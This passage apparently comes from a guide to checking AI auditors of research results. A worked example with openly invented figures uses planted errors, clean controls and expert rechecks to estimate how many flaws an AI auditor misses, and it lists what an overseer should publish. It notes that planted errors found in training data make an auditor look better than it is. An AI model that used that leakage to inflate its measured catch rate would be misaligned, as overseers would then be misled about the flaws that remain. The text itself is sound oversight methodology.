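Suppose a project has 1,000 results, each a single claim with its code and logs, and an expert needs half a day to check one. The overseer fixes the rules and sample sizes before the audit starts. The outcomes in the table are invented.

| Step | Results | Expert days | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor checks every result | 1,000 | 0 | 120 downgraded |
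| The auditor checks planted errors | 50 | 6 | 40 caught |
| The auditor checks clean controls | 60 | 30 | 3 downgraded |
| Experts recheck random downgrades | 40 | 20 | 28 deserved |
| Experts recheck random accepted results | 150 | 75 | 9 flawed |

The plan takes 131 expert days, compared with 500 to check everything, and would cost about $105,000 at an assumed $800 a day. The AI audit can be much cheaper. Auditing 1,000 papers would cost $300 with the most successful system in Litvak's test, at $0.30 per paper, and about $50,000 with the commercial service Refine.ink, at about $50 per paper. An auditor that reruns code may cost more than $0.30 per paper. If the results were whole papers and each review took three days, which Gusev and Bernal Neira assume but consider short, the plan would take more than 750 expert days. Such a project would probably have to accept smaller samples and wider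 intervals.

The self-correction rate is 12%. The planted errors give an S of 80% and the clean controls give an F of 5%, so the formulas give a flawed share of 9.3% and a remaining error of 2.1%. But experts found flaws in 9 of the 150 accepted results, or 6%, with an interval of about 3% to 11%. Chance could explain part of the gap, since 50 planted errors give only a rough estimate of S. The experts' figure still deserves more weight because it comes from the project's own flaws.

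The expert checks also give a catch rate for natural flaws. If 70% of the 120 downgrades were deserved, the auditor caught about 84 flawed results. If 6% of the 880 accepted results are flawed, it missed about 53, so its catch rate was about 61%. That is well below its 80% on the plants, which suggests that the plants were too easy. The other 36 downgrades were mistakes among about 863 sound results, so F was 4.2%, close to the estimate from the controls. An overseer short of money should therefore drop the clean controls before cutting the expert checks. The controls are most useful for testing a new auditor before it starts work.

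A second auditor from another developer, preferably with different tools, can check the 190 results that the experts recheck at little extra cost. Suppose it catches 21 of the 28 flawed results that the first auditor caught (75%) but only 3 of the 9 that it missed (33%). If the auditors' errors were independent, these shares should be about equal. The two-audit formula would estimate about 108 flaws across the whole project, compared with 137 from the expert checks. Nine missed flaws are too few to measure the dependence precisely, but a gap this large is a reason to treat the formula's estimate as a minimum. Running the second auditor on the other 730 accepted results is also worthwhile, since it might find a third of the flaws that remain there.

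### What to publish beside the rate

An overseer who publishes the 12% should add enough for readers to estimate how many flaws remain:

- the number of results downgraded and audited, what counts as one result and as a serious flaw, and the stage and period of the audit;
- how many accepted results experts checked at random, how many were flawed, and the interval for the remaining error;
- the share of rechecked downgrades that were deserved;
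- the catch rate for each type of planted error, how the overseer made the plants, and whether the auditor could recognize them;
- the false-downgrade rate and how experts certified the controls;
- the models, prompts and tools used, and whether the auditor could see the code and logs;
- the number of objections that the producer left unresolved.

Any summary should put the expert check first. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) points out that a catch rate on planted errors and the remaining error calculated from it are a single piece of evidence.

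Planted errors should stay private while they are in use, because a published set can end up in the next auditor's training data. Litvak published the 100 planted errors anyway, reasoning that anyone can repeat the exercise with 10 new papers. A project could publish each set after retiring it, so that outsiders can judge how hard the errors were to find.

For the invented project, a short notice could read: "We downgraded 120 of 1,000 claims before release. Experts then checked a random 150 of the other 880 and found 9 flawed. We estimate that between 3% and 11% of those 880 were flawed when the auditor accepted them. We have corrected the 9." If the project replaces the producer or the auditor, the notice no longer describes its current work, and the overseer should repeat the expert checks.
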